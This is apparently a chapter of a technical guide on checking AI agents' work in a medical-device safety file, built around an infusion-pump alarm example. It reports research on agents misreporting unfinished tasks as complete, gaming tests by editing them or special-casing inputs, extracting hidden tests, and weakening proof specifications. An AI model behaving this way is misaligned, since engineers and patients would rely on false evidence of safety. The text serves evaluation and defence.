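These intervals overlap, but the same cases appear in every row, so the differences are more certain than the rates. Rules alone lowered the rate by 2.8 percentage points (interval from a fall of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5). Adding the checker lowered it by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3), and the two together lowered it by 6.2 (3.0 to 9.5). These averages across agents were exploratory. In the analysis planned in advance, the team examined each agent separately and could not establish an effect for any of them. The choice of agent made a larger difference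 than the safeguards. With permissions only, the rate was 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

Most blocks stopped correct work. With the rules and the checker together, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) were justified. With the rules alone, 71 of 196 (36%) were justified, and half of the unnecessary blocks came from the rule that refuses any status without a defined check. In the simulation, the unnecessary blocks did little harm because the agents revised their requests and completed about as many tasks as before. If every block went to an engineer, about two out of three interruptions would be unnecessary, and the engineer might start approving blocked requests without checking them.

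A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block. In one of these, an agent recorded a blood clot in the lung as "definitely absent" and attributed this to a final report. It had relied on an outside scan from two days earlier, while the department's own report was still a draft. The rule blocked the word "final", so the agent deleted the status and saved the rest.

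#### Why a stronger checker did not help

The checker was Gemma-4-31B, which is small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. For two of the agents, the team repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker. Serious errors were 2.1 percentage points more frequent, with an interval from 4.3 points fewer to 8.4 more, so a modest benefit is still possible. Claude Sonnet 5.5 blocked about half as many actions as Gemma (135 against 240), and a similar share of its blocks were justified (28% against 32%).

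Eminovic and colleagues think the remaining errors come from misleading content that looks well supported. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not a serious error followed. Of the 268 seriously wrong statements in these variants, 156 (58%) cited that document as their source. A support check would pass many of these statements because the cited document contains the claim. The checker also needs a basis for ranking documents, such as a rule that the department's own signed report outranks a letter quoting the patient.

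The error rates will not apply to a safety file. The documents were short, invented and in German, and nobody compared the program's scoring with an independent radiologist's. A Claude model also helped to draft the cases, which may have favoured the Claude agent. But citing yesterday's X-ray for today's scan is the same error as citing TR-07 for release 1.1, and the same kind of rule stops both.

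### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

Of the 502 serious violations in the Charité study, 275 (55%) arose when the agent reported completion. In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and there was no record that anyone had told the doctor who ordered the scan. The agent reported the task as complete without asking anyone to call the doctor.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied such false reports, for example of a refund that was not in the database, in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. Across all tasks, 616 conversations, or about 6%, ended with a false report of success. In airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended this way, compared with 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could test whether the repair had worked. A second party who can check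 the result may well discourage false reports, but only telephone support had one, so other differences could explain the gap.

LLM judges were poor at spotting these false reports. Five models, tested with several kinds of instructions, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. Advani also trained a simple program on the words in such conversations. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for review, the program found 72% of the false reports and the best judge found 13%.

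The program had an advantage, because word patterns in the closing messages had also helped to define which reports were false. But it also beat the judges on a second set of tasks, where the labels came from a database and the program was given only the agent's actions (0.95 against 0.54). The judges included GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so current ones may do better. Half of what the program flagged at that rate was fine, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

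For a safety file, the maker can do better than either by checking the records. Suppose the limit in SR-12 changes to 240 seconds, and the agent has to update every item that cites the old version, version 3. The software itself lists those items and rejects the completion report while any of them still cites version 3, unless the agent has sent a question about that item to a named engineer. The wording of the agent's closing message therefore doesn't affect the outcome.

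### Giving the checker better instructions

A model told only to "review this document" may do little checking. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, some reversed a conclusion, and some misdescribed a figure. Two older open models reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the images, they found 22.2%.

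One instruction doubled the catch rate, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. With text alone and the ordinary prompt, one model found 36% of the altered numbers and the other found 1%, while neither found any reversed trend. Adding the figures lowered detection, and half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had never received. Alharbi used one of the two reviewing models to judge whether each review, including its own, had found each error. A human check of 63 judgements confirmed 92% of them.

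The pump maker could instruct its checker in the same way: "For each test cited, compare the release, flow rate and threshold in the report with those in the statement." When an instruction is this precise, a fixed rule can often do the comparison instead. The pump maker can then use the checker for checks that can't be reduced to comparing fields.

#### Scoring each step against a written guideline

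A maker can also give the checker a professional standard to judge by. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, did this for agents that diagnose three abdominal diseases from hospital records.

1. Software retrieves the clinical guideline for the agent's final diagnosis.
2. For each step the agent took, a model answers whether the step follows the guideline. The score *s* is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together.
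3. The software converts each score to log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which is positive above 0.5 and negative below it.
4. It adds these up, halving the weight of a step for each step that follows it.
5. A statistical model fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct.

For the pump, the guideline might be the manufacturer's procedure for reusing test results. Suppose the steps score 0.9 for finding SR-12, 0.8 for finding TR-07, and 0.2 for drawing the conclusion without comparing releases. The log-odds are 2.20, 1.39 and −1.39. With weights of ¼, ½ and 1, the weighted sum is −0.14, so the poor last step outweighs the two good ones.

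When the smaller of two models was asked directly how likely the diagnosis was to be right, its answers gave an AUROC of 0.65. The full method reached 0.86 with one guideline and 0.91 with three. Most of the gain depended on the guideline's text. The score was 0.63 with an empty guideline and 0.76 with a short abstract. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs rated the tool's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, and one commented that the scores helped them see where to look.

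The method has two weaknesses when used for a safety file. Half of the test runs were wrong by design, so the probabilities would need to be refitted for an agent that is usually right. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a guideline can be flawed or out of date. If the maker's procedure never mentions comparing releases, the agent's last step can follow the procedure and still omit that comparison.

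### Content that obeys every rule

The pump maker can divide the questions about its file roughly as follows.

| Question | Who or what should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the cited test cover release 1.1? | A rule, which can refuse the entry without asking anyone |
| Has the agent updated every item that cites the old SR-12? | A rule that reads the database |
| Does the entry sound more certain than the report? | An LLM checker, which sends doubtful cases back to the agent and then to a reviewer |
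| Did the agent follow the procedure for reusing tests? | An LLM checker that has the full procedure |
| Did the test reflect how hospitals use the pump? | An engineer |

A fixed rule can make the final decision where it compares recorded facts, but an LLM checker should not. The LLM checker misses too many errors for its approval to replace a review, and it blocks too much correct work for its rejections to be final.

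People still have to answer the last question because a rule covers only conditions that somebody thought of in advance. Suppose the testers do test release 1.1 and write report TR-12, but use a stiffer tubing set that happens to be in the laboratory, with a compliance of 0.0008 mL per mmHg. At 450 mmHg the tubing takes up 0.36 mL, and the alarm sounds after 259 seconds. TR-12 is approved and current, tests SR-12, covers release 1.1 and records a pass, so every rule accepts it. An LLM checker also accepts the statement, because its source fully supports it. But the hospitals use the softer tubing, so the alarm for their patients sounds only after 324 seconds.

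Once somebody notices that tubing matters, the maker can add a rule that compares the tubing in the test with the tubing in the specification. But the next difference may be room temperature, which also changes how far the tubing stretches, and the register has no field for it.

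## Verifying code and tests written by an agent

Suppose the pump maker also has an agent write the alarm software for release 1.1, along with its tests. Engineers can check code more strictly than a hazard entry because they can run tests to see what the software does, whereas a support check only compares the agent's sentence with other text. They can also use programs that search the code for known kinds of fault, or that prove it meets a precise specification for every permitted input. But all these checks can go wrong if the agent that designs them has misread the requirement.

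### A test at the wrong flow rate

A requirements-based test takes its conditions and its expected result from a requirement. For SR-12, the tester blocks the line at 5 mL/h and checks that the alarm sounds within 300 seconds. A program can do the same by feeding simulated pressure readings to the alarm software.

The agent writes its test at 10 mL/h instead, perhaps because it copied the rate from an older test. At the new threshold of 450 mmHg, the tubing takes up 0.45 mL, which the pump delivers in 162 seconds. The alarm then sounds and the test passes. At 5 mL/h, the rate in SR-12, the same software takes 324 seconds to sound the alarm and fails.

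A test at the right rate would still cover only the conditions the tester chose. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but one agent, Claude Code, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines.

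Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its measured score without achieving the real goal. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs. But the gap also includes programs that used no such trick but whose parts failed to work together. The pump's maker should therefore test the blockage alarm both on its own and while the battery alarm is sounding.

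Some code that passes its tests is also not good enough to keep. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

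The agents in METR's study had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. Tests written for one change can also be too strict and reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI points out. When a test fails, an engineer should therefore check the test against the requirement before asking the agent to change the code.

### Coverage and static analysis

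Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, so full branch coverage of a yes/no decision requires tests that reach both outcomes.

The core of the alarm software is a single decision to sound the alarm if the pressure has reached the threshold. During the agent's test at 10 mL/h, the pressure starts below the threshold and rises past it, so the test reaches both outcomes and scores 100% on both measures. A test at 5 mL/h would score the same. High coverage therefore does not show that the tests used the right conditions, although low coverage does reveal untested code. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) notes that a test can even reach full branch coverage without checking the function's result.

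Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool can find a possible division by zero, a variable that the program reads before setting it, or a breach of coding rules. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking LLM-written code against the rules of MISRA, a car-industry association, in safety-critical work. Static analysis covers conditions that no test has tried, but it would not flag the pump's threshold of 450, because 450 is a valid number.

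*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) shows the same limit in a small trial with car software. For one module, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o both wrote code that compiled and passed an automated check of its non-functional requirements. The more important property, that the module did its job, remained unproven because a separate verification tool ran out of time.

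### Testing a rule over many inputs

In a property-based test, an engineer states a rule that should always hold, and software generates many inputs to try to break it. For example, the rule might be that the alarm must sound within 300 seconds at every flow rate from 5 to 50 mL/h. Release 1.1 breaks this rule only at rates below 5.4 mL/h.

Random inputs could easily miss such a narrow range. If the software picks rates evenly between 5 and 50 mL/h, fewer than 1% fall below 5.4 mL/h, and 100 random tests have a 41% chance of missing the fault. The maker should therefore include both 5 and 50 mL/h in every run, since the 5 mL/h input would expose the fault.

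A rule can also compare two results, which helps when nobody knows the exact answer. For instance, doubling the flow rate should halve the delay. This check would catch many programming mistakes, but release 1.1 passes it, with delays of 324 and 162 seconds.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. Software makes a small change to the code, producing a version called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If a test that passed on the original now fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The result for a whole set of tests is

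mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants that behave differently from the original.

Suppose one mutant raises the pump's threshold from 450 to 800 mmHg.

| Software | Threshold | Delay at 10 mL/h | Delay at 5 mL/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0 | 300 mmHg | 108 seconds | 216 seconds |
| Release 1.1 | 450 mmHg | 162 seconds | 324 seconds |
| Mutant | 800 mmHg | 288 seconds | 576 seconds |

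The mutant passes the agent's test by 12 seconds, although at 5 mL/h a patient would wait almost ten minutes for the alarm. An engineer who asks why the mutant survived will find that the test accepts any threshold up to 833 mmHg, twice the highest value that meets SR-12, and will then notice that the test uses the wrong flow rate. When the engineer corrects the rate, the test fails on release 1.1 even without the mutation.

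The result depends on which mutants the tool creates. A mutant with a threshold of 900 mmHg takes 324 seconds at 10 mL/h, so the agent's test would kill it and look sound. For safety limits, engineers should choose some mutants themselves, including some with values just beyond what the requirement allows.

Agents' tests often let mutants survive. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), agents' own tests killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants of code the agents had changed, while tests the agents had not seen killed 77.1%. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a mutant replaced the entire body of an email-handling function with a statement that returned zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it covered only a case in which zero was the right answer.

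A high mutation score can also make tests look better than they are. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* describes mutants that count as killed because they crash, even though the test never checked the behaviour in question.

### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

If one agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misreading of a requirement can enter both. Suppose the agent writes a safeguard that stops engineers from setting a threshold too high to meet SR-12, but wrongly applies the limit at 10 mL/h. The safeguard then allows values up to 833 mmHg instead of 417. The agent's test also uses 10 mL/h, so it passes despite the error.

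In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests find faults. They had five LLMs write programs and tests, and compared the programs' output with that of a reference solution. They discarded 59% of the faulty programs because almost any test would have revealed the fault. From the rest, they kept only the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, which left 6,066 faults.

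In the study, a test triggers a fault if its input makes the program give a wrong answer. It detects the fault only if it also checks for the right answer and therefore fails.

| Tests chosen to maximise | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

All three kinds of test suite detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The tests often made the code produce a wrong answer, but their expected results were wrong too. When the researchers asked the models to work out expected results from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. These faults were chosen for their difficulty, so the tests would catch a much larger share of all faults. But a misread flow rate is the kind of fault that survives, because the test uses the faulty code's output as the expected result.

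A model given faulty code may treat the code's behaviour as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models generated the tests from faulty code. The maker should be especially careful when it asks an agent to "add tests" to existing software. Such tests can show that a later change has altered the software's behaviour, but not that the original behaviour was correct.

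### Agents that exploit the tests

An agent can also understand a test correctly and get round it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the written task, so any agent that passed must have violated the task description. Although the agents had instructions to stop and report faulty tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks made by changing one expected value in tests from real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of similar tasks built from short programming puzzles.

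Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test input and returned the expected answer, which is called special-casing. A few redefined "equals" so that any comparison succeeded, or wrote a function that changed its answer depending on how many times the test had called it.

The problem remains in newer models, though its extent varies widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the puzzle version with three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Adding one sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case the tests cut its passes from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. These rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

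The pump's agent would face such a task if the maker gave it a correct test at 5 mL/h and told it to keep the threshold at 450 mmHg. It might add a line that lowers the threshold only when the flow rate is exactly 5 mL/h. The test would then pass, but at 5.1 mL/h the alarm would still take 318 seconds. A property-based test with several rates between 5 and 5.4 mL/h would expose the special case.

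Hiding the tests does not help if the agent can find them. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

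The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. A device maker that judges agents by the tests they pass could misjudge them in the same way.

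### Making the tests independent

The maker can have a second agent write the tests from SR-12 without showing it the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) tried this on ten real bugs with five models. The expected results the models wrote agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software under test, although quality varied widely between bugs and models. The study was a small pilot, but it supports keeping the code out of the test writer's input.

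A second agent may still misread the requirement in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The researchers ran a million test cases on each of the 48 agent-written versions that passed an initial screening. In 429 cases, two or more versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

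Independent versions still helped, since the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131 when three programs voted on each answer. The maker can therefore expect a separate test writer to catch some misreadings, but it should also remove ambiguity from the requirement. If SR-12 said only "at low flow", two agents could both take that to mean 10 mL/h.

Tests written separately from the code also need detailed requirements. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests from a specification alone. One agent's tests killed 25.5% of mutants with a detailed specification, but only 4.0% with the developers' own documentation, which was often brief and incomplete. A maker with sparse requirements would have to improve them first, which may take longer than writing the tests.

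The maker can stop an agent from altering tests by making them read-only or hiding them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had less information. With read-only tests, the agents regained this performance and could not edit the tests, but they could still special-case them. A practical compromise is to give the agent some read-only tests and run others on a separate machine after it has finished.

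The agent also needs a way to report that it can't complete a task as specified. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the pump example, the agent could use a flag to tell the engineers that the software cannot meet SR-12 with a threshold of 450 mmHg. Someone has to respond to every flag, including the mistaken ones.

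For requirements that affect safety, an engineer should write the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions of each test and the result that counts as a pass. For SR-12, these are a flow rate of 5 mL/h, the release's actual threshold, the tubing that hospitals use, and an alarm within 300 seconds. The agent can then write the test program, and a rule check can confirm that its values match the criteria. Writing criteria for 300 requirements would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each. Engineers can misread a requirement too, so a second person should check the values that matter most.

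### What a proof can show

A test tries particular inputs, while a formal proof covers every input that the specification allows. To write one, somebody first has to express the requirement in a formal language. A simple specification for the pump's timing might say:

- assume: flow = 5 mL/h and compliance = 0.001 mL per mmHg
- guarantee: delay ≤ 300 seconds.

A program called a verifier then checks whether the code meets the guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus is a verifier for Rust programs, and Lean checks mathematical proofs, including proofs about code. Release 1.1 breaks this guarantee, so no valid proof exists and the verifier would reject the code.

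Writing proofs used to take experts a lot of time. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave ordinary LLMs formal specifications and had them write both the code and the proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested the narrower job of writing proofs for existing systems software in Rust, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of its 849 tasks.

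In the strongest result, from October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write proofs for 1,007 Rust programs (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). It proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. *VeriContest* (May 2026), the source of these programs, had reported a best success rate of 13.82% for proofs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier models wrote proofs for Verus instead of Lean and had only one attempt, without feedback. But for short programs with a specification already written, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle.

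Research on safety-critical software is less advanced. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) had an LLM write Java code, extracted formal models from it and checked them with three verification tools. They call the resulting evidence a step towards certification. *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) describes an LLM that writes code to convert data from newly connected devices into a standard health format, and a theorem prover that checks the code. Both projects address well-defined parts of a system. The pump maker could similarly start with its alarm logic and dose calculations, where it can state the correct result exactly.

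### When "verified" means very little

A verifier's approval shows only that a program meets the guarantees that were checked. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no guarantee about the result. Dafny had checked other things, such as whether the program would eventually finish. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a definition in a separate specification. The original system's instructions did not ask for such guarantees, so the figures are better evidence of how little "verified" can mean than of dishonesty by the model.

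An agent can also get a proof accepted by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) blocks both with fixed rules. It compares the specification with the original and rejects any code that contains commands for skipping a proof. A maker should do the same and store the approved specification where the agent cannot change it.

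A sound proof still covers only what its specification states. Breen and colleagues' system produced verified programs for 127 of 200 easy and medium programming tasks, but only 38 of these programs passed the original tests. The other 89 took too long or used too much memory, though none gave a wrong answer. The specifications mostly set no limits on time or memory, and converting the programs from Dafny to Python slowed some of them down. For the pump, a proof that the alarm decision is correct would not show that the processor makes that decision in time while also updating the display.

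### Checking the specification

People make mistakes in formal specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to examine 161 specifications that people had written in Lean for a public test set. The agents found faults in 80 of them, and the test set's creators accepted every finding. Earlier researchers had flagged only 18 of the same specifications using property-based testing, mostly for guarantees that were too weak.

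One way to check a specification is to run it on examples with known answers. It should accept every correct result and reject every wrong one. For SR-12, it should accept a delay of 216 seconds at 5 mL/h and reject one of 324 seconds. If the agent mistakenly wrote the specification for 10 mL/h, the specification would set no limit at 5 mL/h and would accept both delays, which would expose the error. An engineer has to write the examples from their own reading of SR-12, or the examples may repeat the agent's mistake.

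Vempaty and colleagues applied this kind of check to 1,316 programs that had already passed both a verifier and a set of tests. Only 41% passed the full set of checks, which also compared the specification's assumed conditions with those in a reference. Serbanuta and colleagues could run 658 of their 1,007 specifications on both correct and deliberately wrong cases. For the others, including some whose cases took too long to run, they relied mainly on reviews by an agent, some of which covered only samples. They found no faulty specification.

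Running examples cannot show whether the assumptions match the real pump. A verifier would accept a proof that release 1.1 meets SR-12 if the specification assumed the stiffer tubing from TR-12. To check the assumed tubing compliance, somebody has to measure the tubing that hospitals use.

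## Finding what is missing from a hazard analysis

Omissions are the hardest errors to check for. An engineer can question a wrong assumption about the tubing because it appears in the risk file. If the agent leaves a hazard out of the file, a reviewer has no statement to compare with a source, no safety item to accept or reject, and no requirement to write a test from.

### Hazards, harms and failure modes

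In risk management, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard, and harm is the injury or damage to health that can follow. If the pump stops delivering a blood-pressure drug and no nurse knows, the harm is a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to search for such chains. Engineers go through the parts of a device or the steps of a process, ask how each one could fail, and record the causes and effects of each failure mode. They then score its severity, its occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and its detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

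risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability.

In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 of the 62 studies used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA starts from failures, so it can miss harm that occurs while every part works as designed.

### The surge that the agent leaves out

Suppose the pump maker asks its agent to update the hazard analysis for release 1.1. The agent finds the new pressure threshold and adds two entries, one for the late alarm and one for under-infusion, where the patient receives too little drug. Both entries are accurate and well sourced, but the agent leaves out what happens when the nurse clears the blockage.

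When the nurse straightens the kink, the stretched tubing springs back and pushes its extra drug into the vein within seconds. The volume of this surge is

surge = threshold pressure × compliance.

This is 300 × 0.001 = 0.30 mL in release 1.0 and 450 × 0.001 = 0.45 mL in release 1.1, which is 50% more. At 5 mL/h, the patient would normally receive 0.45 mL over 324 seconds. A patient whose blood pressure has fallen for lack of the drug gets all the missing drug at once, and their blood pressure may rise sharply.

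The surge also affects more settings than the late alarm does. At 50 mL/h, the alarm sounds well within the limit, but the tubing still releases 0.45 mL. An engineer who looks only at slow infusions would underestimate the effect of the new threshold.

This analysis would pass all the earlier checks because the sources support both entries and every required field has a value. Comparing the agent's input with its output, as HAIMEDA does, would not reveal the omission either if none of the retrieved documents mentions the surge.

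Yet specialists know this hazard well. The international standard for infusion pumps, IEC (2012), describes test equipment for measuring the alarm threshold and the volume of the surge, which it calls a bolus. A British government guide, *Infusion systems* (2013), has a section on the bolus at a blockage alarm. Once somebody has listed the hazard, engineers can reduce it, for example by running the motor backwards after the alarm to relieve the pressure.

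### What researchers have tried, and what they should measure

In their August 2026 review of 90 papers, Gangopadhyay and colleagues found recurring faults, including missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak risk controls. Of the 90 papers, 38 relied mainly on prompting, 15 relied on retrieval from stored documents, and 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them. Few dealt directly with medical devices.

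The team proposes several measures for judging an agent's hazard analysis. Suppose the pump agent drafts 28 entries. Experts judge 24 correct, but four of those repeat other entries, which leaves 20 different hazards. Engineers who have not seen the draft list 15 hazards, ten of which are also on the agent's list.

| Measure | Definition | Pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the experts' hazards that the agent found | 10 of 15 (67%) |
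| Correctness | Share of the agent's entries that experts judge correct | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Unsupported-claim rate | Share of entries with claims that the evidence does not support | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Traceability | Share of entries linked to requirements, design, controls or test evidence | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Review effort | Expert time needed to decide on the entries | 4.7 hours, at ten minutes each |

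Coverage is the only measure that shows whether hazards are missing. A list with a single hazard could score perfectly on all the others. Coverage depends on the experts' list, which may be incomplete, so Gangopadhyay and colleagues treat that list as a baseline and want any disagreement between experts recorded. Coverage also weights every hazard equally, so missing a surge lowers the score as much as missing a scratch on the display. The maker should therefore calculate coverage separately for hazards that could kill or seriously injure a patient.

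### Experiments on agent-drafted analyses

Four experiments cited in the review show that coverage is hard to measure. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examined software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed this software, and one earlier study had listed 290 possible failure modes. Each team member chose one of four models, wrote their own prompts and asked for more failure modes. The models produced 190 candidates, of which the team excluded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 new failure modes.

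Three of these had risk priority numbers above 125, the threshold an earlier study used for high risk. All three concerned unclear responsibility, such as users skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Staff at two South African centres agreed that this could happen, though they already had safeguards against it. The experiment shows that models can add useful entries to a mature analysis. But it counted only new failure modes, so it does not show how many of the known ones the models would have missed if they had started from nothing.

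*An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from failure modes identified by people. It collects 728 of them from ten earlier analyses and reduces them to 419 distinct ones. During the trial, users submitted 14 more. Several of these were missing from the collection, including booking a patient for external and internal radiotherapy on the same day. The collection was therefore incomplete even though it drew on ten analyses, but 14 submissions are not enough to show how much was missing.

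The toolkit also includes a GPT-4o assistant that discusses the failure modes. In seven documented tests, its advice was plausible, but every answer was only partly correct and contained invented details, most often references to sections of a guideline. The 51 professionals who answered a survey still gave the assistant a median effectiveness rating of four out of five. A maker should not take such ratings as evidence of accuracy.

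In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, engineers ask how each part of a plant could depart from its intended operation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant diagram and prompt, and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so wording similar to an expert's evidently doesn't guarantee valid scenarios. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, whereas an engineer might change the equipment.

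*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports the highest coverage figures. ChatGPT analysed four kinds of machine, and experts reviewed its answers. According to the study, the model found 90% to 100% of the hazards, and its answers agreed fully with a published reference after the experts' feedback.

But the prompts revealed the main hazards. For the weaving machine, the reference hazard was crushing between two parts, the reed and the temple, when the machine restarts unexpectedly. The prompt told ChatGPT to focus on exactly that. The experts also corrected the model until its answers matched the reference, so full agreement was their condition for stopping rather than a finding. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner, and the prompts provided similar cues. For release 1.1, an equivalent prompt would ask the agent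 to "focus on the surge when a blockage clears", which nobody could write without already knowing the hazard.

### Searching for gaps

Structured guide words make an analyst consider more than the obvious failure. In a HAZOP, the analyst combines words such as "no", "less" and "more" with each quantity and each stage of operation. For the pump's blockage alarm, part of the grid might look like this:

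| Guide word | While the line is blocked | When the nurse clears it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The patient receives no drug | The pump does not restart |
| Less | A partial blockage slows the drug without an alarm | The nurse restarts the pump at too low a rate |
| More | The pressure makes a connector leak | **The tubing releases 0.45 mL at once** |
| Late | The alarm sounds after 324 seconds | The nurse restarts the pump too late |

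Both of the agent's entries are in the middle column. Asking about "more" at the next stage of operation leads almost directly to the surge.

An agent can fill in such a grid, and a rule check can confirm that no cell is empty, but a full grid may still contain poor entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a related method in which a program lists every control action and each way it could be unsafe, and a model fills in the entries. In one reported analysis, the model filled all 156 slots and marked none as "not applicable". The program's structure guaranteed most of this completeness. When models from five vendors analysed the same kinds of hardware system, the thoroughness of their work varied more than threefold.

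A grid also covers only the stages someone put in it. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps sets a good starting boundary, because it treats the tubing, the connected network, the patient, the user and the surroundings as parts of the pump system. An analysis of the software alone would leave out the stretching tubing.

A separate expert analysis can find hazards that the agent did not consider. The engineers should finish their list before they see the agent's, or they may spend their time correcting its entries instead of looking for missing hazards. A separate analysis takes time that many organisations lack. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed a children's hospital service where staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight; participants had no time for seven of the others. The pump maker could limit the separate analysis to functions that can cause serious harm,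 such as the alarm and the dose calculation.

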